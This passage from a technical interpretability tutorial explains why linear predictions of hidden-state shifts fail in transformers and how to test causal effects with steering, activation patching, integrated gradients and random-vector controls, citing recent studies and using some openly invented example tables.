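The first-order prediction takes the model's response to a tiny shift and extends it in a straight line. An added sentence causes a larger shift, and the derivative can change between the baseline state and the shifted one.

A linear prediction can fail when a shift pushes a unit past a threshold. Suppose a unit's output is $\max(0,\, x-1)$, where $x$ starts at 0, and two separate shifts each raise $x$ by 0.6. Either shift alone leaves the output at 0, but both together raise $x$ to 1.2 and the output to 0.2. The derivative at the start is zero, so the first-order prediction is zero in all three cases.

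When effects don't add, it is also hard to say how much each shift contributes. If a researcher adds only one of the two shifts, it seems to have no effect. If the researcher starts with both and removes either one, the output falls from 0.2 to 0, so each seems to account for the entire effect. The same can happen with parts of a single prompt's shift, such as those at different token positions.

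### Nonlinear steps inside the model

Each block, like the unembedding, receives a rescaled copy of the hidden state, so the effect of a shift can't keep growing in proportion to its length. Take a shift of length $s$ perpendicular to the state $h$, and a readout direction parallel to the shift. After one normalisation, the actual effect divided by the first-order prediction is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (s/\|h\|)^2}}$$

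Normalization divides the shifted state by its new length, so a shift perpendicular to the original state changes the logits less than a linear prediction that keeps the original scale. The actual change is 89% of the predicted one for a shift half as long as the state, 71% for one of equal length and 45% for one twice as long. The same rescaling shrinks everything else in the state, so a long shift also reduces the size of logits that it doesn't act on directly.

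A large shift can switch attention from one token to another. Suppose a head chooses between two earlier tokens, and the first token's score is 5 higher. The second then gets 0.7% of the attention. If a shift raises the second token's score by 10, that token gets 99.3%. The derivative at the baseline predicts a rise of only 7 percentage points, because the softmax is nearly flat there. The score is also a dot product of a query and a key, so moving the query by $\delta_q$ and the key by $\delta_k$ adds a term $\delta_q\cdot\delta_k$ that the first-order prediction leaves out.

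Feed-forward units have thresholds like the one in the example, usually with a smoother bend. In most current models they are also gated, meaning each unit multiplies two readings of the hidden state. If a shift raises both readings from 1 to 2, their product rises by 3, but the first-order approximation predicts a rise of 2.

A large shift switches many such units on or off. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) replaced the hidden state at the last position with mixtures of its values under two prompts. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates changed sign between one prompt's value and the other's. The output need not change direction as many times, because the kinks of many units can average out. A count of switched units is therefore a poor guide to how far off the linear prediction will be.

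The final softmax adds the error in probabilities described earlier, which can even produce predicted probabilities outside the range 0 to 1. At a probability of 0.95, the derivative predicts that adding 1.61 to the log-odds raises the probability to 1.03. Predicting the log-odds first and then converting them to a probability removes this error.

### Later components that compensate

When researchers remove or weaken one component of a model, later components often partly restore the output, an effect called self-repair. Self-repair causes an error in a linear prediction only if the compensation is not proportional to the change, because the Jacobian already includes proportional compensation.

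Recent measurements suggest that compensation is roughly proportional within the normal range of activations. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) tested four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on whether simple statements were true. In each model, one or two feed-forward units accounted for more than half the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these units in steps from their value for a true statement to their value for a matching false one, and then beyond it. At each step, they recorded how much 81 later directions contributed to the verdict.

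The contribution had a reliable slope in 68 of the 81 cases, opposing the change in 52 and reinforcing it in 16. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the responses at two others with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model, but the responses levelled off past the value for the false statement. The opposition was already present in the unmodified model, so removing a component releases it rather than activating a backup. Rescaling by the final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that was checked.

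The evidence covers one task, and the researchers picked the 81 directions because their weights favoured or suppressed words about truth. The effects were also not always additive. In models with two main units, small changes to both at once moved the later directions by more than the sum of the separate effects.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found opposition in ordinary runs too. In five of seven model families, layers tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had added, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between the two contributions. When the researchers scaled the earlier layer's output between zero and double its usual size, the cosine changed almost linearly. Cosine ignores length, so the size of the correction may not be proportional to the earlier layer's output. Beyond double, the correction began to weaken.

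The reversal was also selective. The next layer almost completely cancelled some of the 50 strongest directions in the earlier layer's output and strengthened others by about half. Together, these 50 directions held a little over 15% of the output's variance. A shift along one of the cancelled directions may therefore be largely gone one layer later. A Jacobian would account for this cancellation, but the logit lens would not. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering often needs very large vectors because the shift has to exceed the model's capacity to correct it, but they didn't test this.

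Compensation can also run out. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text, one at a time from the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. As they did, other heads' suppression of the copied word fell almost to zero. Once suppression reaches zero, it can't fall further to offset another removal, so the next change of the same size may have a larger effect.

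### Flat regions and sudden jumps

Together, these steps can keep the output nearly constant around a hidden state and then change it abruptly farther away. Janiak and colleagues saw this when they moved the state after the first layer of Qwen2-0.5B from one prompt's value to another's. For prompts with quite different continuations, the output barely changed at first, jumped partway, and then barely changed again. For similar prompts, such as two that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost linearly.

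Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were sharper in larger models and later in training. Models with random weights showed almost no jumps. When the researchers mixed the states after the seventh layer of a slightly larger Qwen model, the jump was still present but gentler. When the output jumps like this, the derivative at the baseline is close to zero even though the full shift changes the prediction completely. The derivative is still correct for small shifts, which is why Picozzi's measurements with deliberately small shifts matched the theory so well.

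Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured where the flat region ends in different directions. They rotated a hidden state at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and recorded the angle at which the state near the end of the network had moved past a threshold. They then did the same for mixtures of two directions and fitted the boundary

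$$\left(\frac{u_1}{c_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{u_2}{c_2}\right)^p = 1$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the amounts of each direction and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the amounts needed to reach the threshold with one direction alone. With $p = 2$, only the overall size of the shift matters, once each direction is measured in units of its own threshold. A larger $p$ means that the two directions behave more as if each had its own threshold, so a mixture needs a stronger push.

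In Gemma-2-9B, the average $p$ was 2.42 for mean differences between matched prompts, such as sentences about him and about her, and 2.03 for random directions. The researchers also found values above 2 in five other models, and they interpret this as a sign that models suppress noise while preserving meaningful directions. The effect on a prediction is modest, since with $p = 2.42$ an equal mixture has to be only about 6% longer than either direction alone to reach the threshold. The flat region itself is a far bigger problem for predicting the effect of a shift than its exact shape.

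### Adding up derivatives along the shift

There is an exact formula for a shift of any size. Let $f$ be the remaining layers and $J$ their Jacobian. At a fraction $t$ of the way from $h$ to $h+\delta$, the output changes at the rate $J(h+t\delta)\,\delta$. Adding up these changes from start to finish gives

$$f(h+\delta) - f(h) = \left(\int_0^1 J(h+t\delta)\,dt\right)\delta$$

The first-order prediction uses $J$ only at the start of the path. In the threshold example, the two shifts together move $x$ by 1.2. The derivative is 0 for the first five sixths of the path and 1 for the last sixth, so integrating it along the path gives $1.2/6 = 0.2$, the correct answer.

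In practice, one computes the derivative at a few evenly spaced points and averages:

$$f(h+\delta) - f(h) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J\!\left(h + \tfrac{k - 1/2}{K}\,\delta\right)\delta$$

For the log-odds of two tokens, each point takes one backward pass. In the threshold example, the estimate is 0 with one point, 0.3 with four, 0.24 with ten and 0.204 with a hundred. The estimate needs many points when the output jumps sharply, but only a few when it curves gently.

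Two ordinary runs already give the total change in log-odds, so the integral is mainly useful for dividing that total among token positions. If all positions move together from the baseline to the new prompt, the contributions $\int_0^1 g_k(t)\cdot\delta_k\,dt$ add up to the measured change, where $g_k(t)$ is the gradient at position $k$ at point $t$ on the path. If the computed sum differs from the measured change, $K$ is too small. This method is called integrated gradients.

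How the output change is divided between the shifts depends on the path. In the threshold example, the straight path credits each shift with 0.1. Applying one shift fully and then the other credits the first with 0 and the second with 0.2. Both divisions sum to the total change of 0.2, so the model's behaviour at the two endpoints doesn't determine which is right.

Points on the straight path may also be states that no prompt produces. The derivatives there can be unusual, and they count as much as those at the two real states.

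### Prompt Geometry

Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Geometry*, measured how much is lost by looking at the model only at the baseline. They wrote 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and made 50 variants of each by replacing a single token, for a total of 10,200 prompts per model, including the originals. For each pair of prompts from the same message, they compared several distances with the actual difference between the model's next-token predictions, measured by a symmetric version of the KL divergence.

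Three of the distances used the pullback Fisher metric, which measures a change by its effect on the output distribution. The one-point version evaluates the metric at one of the two prompts, the two-point version averages the sizes measured at both, and the path version adds up the sizes of five segments between them. The table gives the mean rank correlation between each distance and the actual difference, computed within each message's set of prompts.

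| Distance | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Fisher, one point | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Fisher, two points | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Fisher, path | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Only the one-point version of the metric, evaluated at the original message, could predict the effect of an edit without running the edited prompt. When Cavanagh and colleagues used it to rank a message's 50 edits, the correlation in Qwen was 0.22, nearly the same as for Euclidean distance. In GPT-2, the correlation was 0.35, compared with 0.06 for Euclidean distance.

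One message read, "someone stole my card can you shut it down". Replacing "you" with the French "Vous" made Qwen answer in French, the largest change produced by any of the 50 edits. The one-point version ranked this edit 26th, and the path version ranked it second. A derivative at the English prompt would be expected to miss a switch from English to French.

The high correlation for the path version follows partly from how the sum is defined. With enough segments, the sum becomes the length of the curve that the model's prediction follows between the two prompts. That curve ends at the two predictions being compared, so it can't be shorter than the direct distance between them. The result also shows that the prediction usually moves fairly directly from one to the other. The path version takes more compute than running the edited prompt, as Cavanagh and colleagues point out, so it can explain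 a change but is no use for forecasting one.

Their measurements also show that the models were more sensitive near the middle of a path, where the embedding is halfway between two tokens' and doesn't match any real token's, than at the real prompts at its ends. The Fisher size of the edit was about four times as large near the midpoint as at the ends in GPT-2, and about 1.6 times as large in Qwen.

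All of this concerns input embeddings, single-token edits and two small models. A shift at a later layer passes through fewer nonlinear steps before the output, so the baseline derivative may predict its effect more accurately. But adding a sentence is a bigger change than rewording one token, which may make the prediction less accurate.

### How the output responds to steering strength

The curve is easier to see with steering, because a researcher can add the same vector $v$ at any strength $\alpha$. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model with no layers between the steered state and the unembedding. Each token's logit then rises by $\alpha M_t$, where $M_t$ depends on how much more likely the token is in examples that show the target concept than in those that don't. As shown earlier, a token gains probability only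 while its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average logit. That average rises faster as $\alpha$ grows, because steering moves probability towards tokens with a high $M$. Tokens with the highest $M$ therefore keep gaining probability, while other target tokens usually gain it until the average rises faster than their own logits, and then lose it.

In the following invented example, $M$ is 3 for "joy", 2 for "happy" and 0 for everything else.

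| Strength | P(happy) | P(joy) | P(either) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The probability of "happy" rises and then falls sharply, even though it is one of the target words. The combined probability of both target words follows an S-shaped curve. Its log-odds rise nearly linearly over the first three steps, by 2.1, 2.3 and 2.5. *Belief Dynamics* (Bigelow et al., 2025) likewise found in experiments that log-odds increase roughly linearly with steering strength.

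Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory on eleven language models with concepts such as joy and evil, usually steering at a middle layer. As steering strength increased, the probabilities of most tokens they plotted rose and then fell, while a few kept rising. How often a concept appeared in the generated text mostly followed an S-shaped curve, except where the output became mostly punctuation. When they steered at the final layer, where the layers the theory omits don't matter, the tokens that dominated at high strength were those with the most extreme $M$. This didn't generally hold at middle layers.

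The straight line in log-odds can't continue forever in a real transformer. As $\alpha$ grows, the normalised final state approaches the normalised steering vector, and the logits approach

$$W_U\, N(v)$$

When the shift is very large, the prompt no longer has any influence on the model's predictions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove this for a vector added at every position. As the proof implies, the prediction error they measured on web text levelled off at high strengths. Near zero, the error grew with the square of the strength. In their theory, this quadratic growth is the Fisher approximation averaged over contexts.

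### Straight and curved paths

Scaling a shift moves the hidden state along a straight line, but the states a model actually produces may lie on a curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the hidden states for each answer at layer 28, and the seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week. A straight line between two days cuts across the inside of the loop, where none of the averages lie.

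Researchers fitted a smooth curve through a model's average hidden states for the days of the week, then replaced its hidden state with points along either the curve or a straight line between two days. Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day. The researchers repeated this with months, letters and ages. On average, outputs along the curve were 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs than those along the straight line.

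The curve passes through the days in order partly because it is constructed to go through the state for each day. To avoid this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they chose a natural sequence of outputs and searched for hidden states that would produce it. The resulting path resembled the fitted curve more than the straight line did. For weekdays, the $R^2$ was 0.77 for the path and 0.42 for the line, but for ages it was only 0.47 for the path and 0.24 for the line.

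The result affects half-strength steering and the path integral, which both depend on the states between the endpoints. It doesn't change the effect of a full shift, because both paths have the same endpoints. The days of the week have a known order, so it was clear which states belonged on the curve. Finding the curve for an instruction such as "The user prefers working from home" would first require prompts that express weaker versions of the preference. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* attributes poor steering results for some behaviours to a similar mismatch between a straight direction and a curved representation, but its evidence is correlational.

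### Halving and doubling the shift

One can test whether a linear prediction is usable for a given shift $\delta$ by adding the shift to the baseline run at half, full and double strength, and comparing each change in log-odds with the first-order prediction $s\,(g\cdot\delta)$, where $s$ is the strength and $g$ is the gradient of the log-odds at the baseline. If the shift covers several positions, all of them are scaled together. The numbers below are invented.

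| Strength | Predicted change | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The prediction is off by a factor of two at full strength. To see whether simple curvature explains this, fit $\Delta(s) = as + bs^2$ to the first two observations:

$$a = 4\Delta(\tfrac12) - \Delta(1), \qquad b = 2\Delta(1) - 4\Delta(\tfrac12)$$

Both coefficients are 0.8 here. The slope $a$ matches the gradient, so the derivative was right and the response curved upwards. At double strength, the fitted curve predicts 4.8, far above the observed 2.1, so the response must have levelled off somewhere after full strength.

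A linear prediction's failure at half strength matters more than its failure at double strength, because half strength lies between two hidden states that real prompts produce, while doubling the shift may push the hidden state well outside the normal range. A prediction that works up to full strength but fails at double strength is still good enough for explaining the prompt's effect, though not for choosing a steering strength.

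Several details affect the result:

- Check each question separately. If every question has a jump but at a different strength, the average can look like a straight line.
- Include a very small strength, such as one twentieth. If the prediction fails even there, the likely cause is a coding error or rounding.
- Report the total probability of the two answers as well, since both may become unlikely at high strength.
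- To test whether two shifts add, run the model with each one and with both, and calculate $\Delta(\delta_1+\delta_2) - \Delta(\delta_1) - \Delta(\delta_2)$. In the threshold example this is 0.2, the whole effect.

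## Testing whether the shift causes the output change

To test whether a shift causes the change in the answer, a researcher has to edit the hidden state while keeping the prompt unchanged. The table lists the main ways to do this for instruction A ("The user prefers working from home").

| Intervention | Edit | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add the mean shift $\bar\delta_A$ to the baseline run | Is the shift enough to change the answer? |
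| Removal | In the run under A, return the component along $\bar\delta_A$ to its baseline value | Is the shift needed for the change? |
| Patching | Replace the whole hidden state in one run with its value from the other | How much of the effect passes through this layer and position? |
| Swapping | Use $\bar\delta_B$ in place of $\bar\delta_A$ | Are the two shifts interchangeable? |

### Running the interventions

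Removal needs a reference value. With $u$ as the unit vector along $\bar\delta_A$, the edited state is

$$h' = h(A) - \big(u\cdot h(A) - u\cdot h(\text{baseline})\big)\,u$$

Some researchers instead set the component along $u$ to zero. The baseline state usually has some component along $u$ too, so setting it to zero can take the state outside its normal range, and the answer may change for that reason rather than because the shift was removed.

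Adding a question's own shift to its baseline state gives exactly the state under A, so this is the same as patching. If patching has a larger effect than adding the mean shift, the difference comes from the part of the shift that is specific to the question. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) contrasts patching, which doesn't require fitting a direction, with learned interventions, whose measured effects can depend on the fitting objective.

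A researcher can try to restore the effect by putting the prompted state into the baseline run, or try to disrupt it by putting the baseline state into the prompted run. In a linear model, the gain from the first would equal the loss from the second. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use logic gates to explain why the two can differ in practice. If the effect needs two components together, restoring only one does nothing, but disrupting either one destroys the effect. If either component is enough, restoring one brings back the whole effect, and disrupting only one does nothing. It is therefore worth patching in both directions.

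After the last layer, patching the last position always transfers the whole effect, so the result is informative only at earlier layers.

### The recovered fraction

The usual summary compares the edited run with the two unedited ones. With $L$ as the log-odds of Yes over No,

$$R = \frac{L_{\text{edited}} - L_{\text{baseline}}}{L_{\text{prompted}} - L_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Zhang and Nanda (2023) use this normalisation in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* and note that the result typically lies between 0 and 1. For edits to the prompted run, the matching quantity is the fraction lost, $1 - R$.

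$R$ can exceed 1 when some parts of the model counteract the instruction. Suppose A adds 2.00 to the log-odds through the last position and subtracts 0.39 through other positions, for a total of 1.61. Patching only the last position then gives $R = 2.00/1.61 = 1.24$, and patching only the other positions gives −0.24. Curvature in the later layers or adding a vector at more than its natural length can also push $R$ above 1.

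When the instruction barely changes the answer to a question, the denominator is close to zero and $R$ becomes erratic. Averaging the numerators and denominators over questions before dividing avoids this, provided the instruction moves the log-odds in the same direction across questions. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) takes the absolute value of the denominator, which suits its purpose of rewarding correct answers. But when an instruction lowers the log-odds, a perfect patch would score −1 under this definition.

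Damage to the model can look like recovery. In the running example, the baseline log-odds is −0.22, so an edit that merely made Yes and No equally likely would raise it to 0 and give $R = 0.14$. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the probabilities of the individual answers.

### Controls

The most common control is a random vector of the same length, which shows whether any shift of that size would have the same effect. One random vector isn't enough, because it can have an effect of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths. Across 109 steering settings in *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), random vectors had almost no effect on average, while the real vectors produced a gain of 0.124 on held-out items.

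Vectors of equal length can disturb the model by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore scaled every vector until it changed predictions on unrelated prompts by the same KL divergence. Their real vector, built to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, raised the log-odds of the intended answer by 4.23, while random directions raised it by 1.12 on average. If the response were linear, the random average would be near zero, because a random vector is as likely as its opposite and their effects would cancel. Some of the rise must therefore come from disturbance in general. Adding and subtracting each vector, then taking half the difference between the two effects, removes the part that doesn't depend on sign. The real vector's effects were 4.23 when added and −3.90 when subtracted, which gives 4.07.

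Random directions are a harder test when they vary as real activations do. Among directions built from the eight main components of the activations, 5% had an effect above 3.84, compared with 2.35 for ordinary random directions. Luo and colleagues also rebuilt the vector after randomly flipping the signs of the individual shifts. Four of these 320 vectors had a larger effect than the real one, and all four had a cosine above 0.80 with it. Using more items wouldn't prevent this overlap, because rescaling restores the length that the average loses when signs are flipped, and much of what remains still lies along the original direction. Researchers who use this control should report the cosine between each sign-flipped vector and the real one.

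A vector can change the output more than random vectors do even if other directions produce much of the same effect. In the same experiment, directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to the real vector produced 73% of its effect. This figure comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model, and it pools several kinds of control vector.

The shift caused by an irrelevant sentence of the same length is a useful control here too. The test questions should differ from those used to measure the shift and choose the layer. Testing several strengths is useful, but only full strength corresponds to what the prompt does. If a vector works only at five times its natural length, it can change the output, but this doesn't show that the prompt changes the output in the same way.

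### Adding a sentence and adding a vector

Adding a vector at one position can sometimes reproduce the effect of adding a token to the prompt. Zhu and Zhu worked out the conditions for a single attention head in October 2026. A new token $p$ adds its own weight $a_p$ and value $v_p$ to the head's weighted average. The head gives the same output without $p$ if an existing token $t$ has the combined weight and the averaged value:

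$$a_t' = a_t + a_p, \qquad v_t' = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}$$

For example, let $t$ have weight 1 and value 0, let $p$ have weight 3 and value 4, and let the other tokens have total weight 4 and value 0. With $p$ in the prompt, the output is $12/8 = 1.5$. Without $p$, giving $t$ a weight of 4 and a value of 3 also produces 1.5. Zhu and Zhu prove that some vector added to $t$ achieves this, as long as the model can change the attention that $t$ receives without changing its value.

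In a full model, the match can fail for several reasons:

- **Other queries.** The vector is tailored to one query. If another position gives $p$ a weight of 1 instead of 3 and the other weights stay the same, the added token produces an output of $4/6 = 0.67$ and the edited token still produces 1.5.
- **More tokens.** A sentence has many tokens, which add conditions. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the mismatch generally grew with the number of prompt tokens.
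- **More heads.** All heads in a layer receive the same added vector. Zhu and Zhu construct a case in which a vector exists for each of two heads but no single vector works for both.
- **More layers.** The proof holds all other hidden states fixed, but an added sentence also changes the states of the tokens after it. Zhu and Zhu don't claim that the two methods are equivalent across a whole model.

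Zhu and Zhu also tested steering on four models and five tasks, using ordinary mean differences as the vectors. Adding the vector only at the last prompt token often kept much of the effect of adding it at every generated token, and it did less harm to the model's other abilities. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting final answers in a box. Steering was better at making the model refuse harmful requests and write final answers in plain text. They chose each steering strength by its results, from a range of 1% to ten times the typical length of an activation, so the tests don't show that a prompt's own shift, at its natural length, would have as large an effect.

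Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, tested shifts at their natural length. They asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to resolve moral dilemmas, with instructions to reason either as a Kantian, who judges an act by the rule it follows, or as a utilitarian, who judges it by the welfare it produces. Another model scored how far each answer applied each framework. For each dilemma, they took the difference between the model's activations under the two instructions at one layer. Adding this difference recovered only about a tenth of the instruction's effect on which framework the model used, about as much as adding a random direction.

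They then replaced the last prompt token's state at every layer with its value under the instruction. This reproduced the prediction for the next token, but the answer that followed still recovered at most a tenth of the effect. The generated tokens could still attend to the rest of the prompt, which contained a neutral instruction. A one-word answer wouldn't reveal this problem, so a successful patch on Yes and No is weak evidence of how the model would continue with an explanation.

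### Swapping one shift for another

In their main experiment, Xu and Sun swapped a vector built from a Kantian instruction for one built from a utilitarian instruction and compared their effects on new dilemmas. Each vector was the activations under its instruction minus those under a neutral instruction. The instructions raised the score for the requested framework and lowered the score for the other. The two vectors, however, had nearly the same effect on each score, differing by at most a few hundredths of a point on a scale from 0 to 1. At the lower strength, from a fifth to more than half of the paired answers were identical word for word.

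This is because most of each vector represented a general request to apply some ethical framework. The part that distinguished the two vectors made up 5% to 8% of each one's squared length, so the cosine between them was 0.84 to 0.90. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone had less in common, and at twice its natural length each moved the answers towards its own tone. A filler paragraph as long as the framework definitions produced a vector with no effect on either score, so added text alone doesn't explain the shared part.

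When a swap shows no difference, the result should be judged against a margin set in advance, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. Xu and Sun set a margin of 1/12 of a point, and all the upper bounds on the difference in their main experiment were below it. That experiment used only eight dilemmas, but the result held on 24 more.

Swapping can also test whether a question's own shift matters or whether any shift towards the same answer would have the same effect. In *Auditing Current-Vector Selectivity in Cross-Model Residual Transfer*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2026) transferred vectors from one model into another, comparing each question's own vector with one of equal length from a different question that had the same correct answer. On moral stories, in a group of three unrelated models, the question's own vector raised the log-odds of the correct answer by 1.91 more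 than the substitute did (95% interval 1.37 to 2.46). In a group of related models, steering worked, with a generic vector towards the correct answer raising the log-odds by 1.98, but the question's own vector had no detectable advantage over the substitute (difference −0.01, 95% interval −0.45 to 0.40).

On a second task, choosing story endings, the differences were 0.12 (−0.05 to 0.30) for the unrelated models and 0.23 (0.08 to 0.37) for the related ones. So the effect of the question's own vector depended on the task as well as the models.

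### Changing the answer format

Another test is to keep the vector fixed and change how the model gives its answer. In August 2026, Gao and colleagues ran this test on NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected depending on context. For instance, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. They built vectors from matched contexts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, always with the options A = taboo, B = normal and C = expected. They added each vector at the position just before the answer, about three quarters of the way through the model's layers.

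They then reassigned the letters. Suppose a vector points from taboo to expected, and the new options are A = expected, B = taboo and C = normal. The vector should raise A relative to B if it represents the meaning, or C relative to A if it represents the original letters. The table gives both effects as changes in log-odds, averaged over models and pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of random vectors. The last column, which isn't from the paper, shows what the effect on meaning would be if each vector only raised one letter, lowered another by the same amount and left the third unchanged.

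| New meaning of A / B / C | Effect by original letter | Effect by meaning | Effect by meaning if only letters mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 | 0 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 | 0 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 | −1.5 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 | −1.5 |

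The vectors followed the letters more than the meaning under every reassignment. But the effects on meaning were at or above the values in the last column, which suggests that the vectors also carried some meaning.

Gao and colleagues next varied the order of the options and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. The effect followed the option's label rather than its place in the list. It weakened with new labels, falling in Mistral from 4.68 to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and to 0.32 with numbers. Qwen was an exception, since its vectors followed meaning more than letters.

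To find which part of the vector was responsible, they computed the gradients of the differences between letter logits on training prompts and took the 4 to 16 main directions, depending on the model. The part of the vector along these directions had 15.4% of the vector's squared length and kept 96.3% of the effect on the original letters. The rest had 84.6% of the squared length and kept 1.0% of the effect, and it still did almost nothing when scaled up to the full vector's length. In Llama, the part along the main directions kept 103.5% of the effect, which is more than 100% because the effects of the two parts don't add exactly.

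By construction, the rest of the vector should have little effect on letters, so the more useful finding is that the part that changed the answer held only about 15% of the vector's squared length. The full vector has a cosine of about 0.92 ($\sqrt{0.846}$) with the part that does almost nothing, so cosine similarity would have mostly missed the part that changed the answer. The effect also depended on the match between the vector and the letters. Random vectors with the covariance of real activations, restricted to the same few directions and the same length, moved the answer probabilities almost as much overall, but their effect on the original letters was only 0.009 on a probability scale, compared with 0.207 for the real part.

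The results also depended on the layer and position. Halfway through the models, vectors of the same length followed meaning slightly more than letters, but at deeper layers they followed letters more. Vectors from the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, had almost no effect on either meaning or letters.

On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the average again favoured letters, but Qwen's vectors favoured meaning under all five reassignments. On Social Chemistry 101, where the model rates actions as bad, ok or good, the average favoured meaning every time. This may be due to layer depth rather than the task, because Gao and colleagues used layers about halfway through three of the four models for Social Chemistry 101, and at that depth the NormBank vectors also favoured meaning.

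Multiple-choice results also failed to predict free text. In two Llama 2 models, a published refusal vector made the refusal option much more likely but didn't increase refusals in open-ended answers. A sycophancy vector made the sycophantic option slightly less likely but made open-ended answers more sycophantic. An increase under one answer format therefore doesn't show whether a shift controls a judgement, the choice of an answer letter or a habit of agreeing.

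Luo and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they tested vectors meant to reduce sycophancy, both when the user was wrong and when the user was right. They used two models and two ways of scoring the answers. In all four combinations, the vector helped when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also made the model do worse when the user was right, as would happen if the vector made the model contradict users in general.

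### The home-or-office question under all four interventions

In the running example, suppose a researcher measures the mean shifts for A and B on other questions about whether home is better than the office, then edits the activation at the last position in one middle layer. All numbers below are invented.

| Run | Log-odds of Yes | Fraction of the 1.61 change |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −0.22 | – |
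| Instruction A | 1.39 | – |
| Baseline plus random vectors of equal length (average) | −0.17 | 0.03 recovered |
| **Addition:** baseline plus $\bar\delta_A$ | 0.75 | 0.60 recovered |
| **Removal:** run under A without the component along $\bar\delta_A$ | 0.91 | 0.30 lost |
| **Patching:** state under A placed in the baseline run | 1.07 | 0.80 recovered |
| **Patching:** baseline state placed in the run under A | 0.59 | 0.50 lost |
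| **Swapping:** baseline plus $\bar\delta_B$, scaled to the length of $\bar\delta_A$ | 0.70 | 0.57 recovered |

Adding the mean shift recovers most of the effect, while adding random vectors recovers almost none, so the direction matters. Patching recovers another 0.20, which is specific to this question. The remaining 0.20 depends on the other positions, whose states the patch left at their baseline values.

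Placing the baseline state in the run under A removes only half the effect, although the opposite patch recovered 0.80 of it. The likely reason is redundancy, since the instruction is still in the prompt and later attention blocks can attend to it again. Self-repair may also contribute. Removing the component along the mean shift reduces the effect less than replacing the whole state does, so other parts of the state must also carry some of the effect.

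On this question, the shifts for A and B look interchangeable. The researcher then uses the same vectors with a new question, whether the office is better than home. The baseline log-odds is now 0.10. Instruction A lowers it by 1.45, as expected, and instruction B raises it by 1.50. But adding either vector raises it, by 0.88 for $\bar\delta_A$ and 0.89 for $\bar\delta_B$, so the recovered fraction for A is −0.61. At this layer, both vectors mostly make the word "Yes" more likely, and neither represents the user's preference. That preference may be represented at an earlier layer or another position.

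Other results would have called for other explanations:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Addition recovers 0.05, removal loses 0.70 | The shift works only together with something else in the run under A |
| Addition recovers 0.05, patching recovers 0.80 | The relevant shift differs between questions and cancels in the mean |
| Patching recovers 0.05 and loses 0.05 | At this layer, the effect runs mainly through other positions |
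| Addition recovers 0.60, random vectors recover 0.50 | Most of the gain comes from disturbing the model |
| With the question reversed, $\bar\delta_A$ lowers the log-odds and $\bar\delta_B$ raises it | The two shifts carry different content, even if they have equal effects on the original question |

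## Why one direction is not yet a mechanism

A mean shift is a measurement that anyone can reproduce, apart from rounding, by repeating the subtraction with the same prompts, layer and position. It does not show which part of the shift changes the answer. Describing a mechanism requires identifying that part, the components that write it into the residual stream, the later components that read it, and the steps by which the output changes.

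Finding the writers is partly bookkeeping. At the last template token both prompts have the same embedding, so the shift after layer $\ell$ is the sum of the changes in the outputs of all blocks up to that layer:

$$\delta_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\Delta a_k + \Delta m_k\big)$$

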